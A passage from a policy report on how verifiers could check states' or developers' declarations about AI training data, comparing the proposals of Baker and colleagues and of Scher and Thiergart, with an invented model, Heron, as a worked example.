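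The proposal extends the tests by Choi and colleagues with checks on the data. A verifier could compare token frequencies with those typical of the declared kind of text, or have an AI model inspect the text. The verifier could also ask the developer to trace a random sample to its origin, such as a position in a public dataset. For synthetic text, the developer would provide the program that generated it.

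Tracing is the most promising way to check the share of rewritten text. If a developer declares that a page is ordinary web text, the verifier could compare it with Common Crawl's copy, and different wording would suggest that a model had rewritten it. But a match would not prove that a person wrote the page, because the web also contains text from chatbots.

Baker and colleagues limit their proposal to activities that occupy thousands of advanced chips for several months. Heron, the invented model, would only just qualify, since its training would take 3,000 H100 chips about two months. The same chips could generate all of its synthetic text in about 15 hours, so that work would not qualify if someone did it separately. The limit also means that the proposal covers a rule about 90% of a model's training data but may not cover a rule about all of it. A verifier could therefore confirm that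 about 19% of Heron's data was code, but might be unable to rule out a small collection on virology.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) concentrates on compute. Its three example goals are to locate AI chips, to show that known chips are not running a large training run, and to confirm that test results belong to the right model. Data centres would keep a register of what their chips do, and a verifier would repeat parts of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust. This involves access to some of the training data, but none of the three goals requires a state to declare its data mixture.

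Most of the technology in both reports still needs development, and Scher and Thiergart expect much of it to take years. Interviews with staff and protected channels for whistleblowers could start much sooner. They may work well for checking data declarations, because the people who built a mixture know about filters, rewritten pages and small special collections that the technical checks can miss. Their effectiveness depends on whether those people are willing to talk, which Baker and colleagues consider uncertain.
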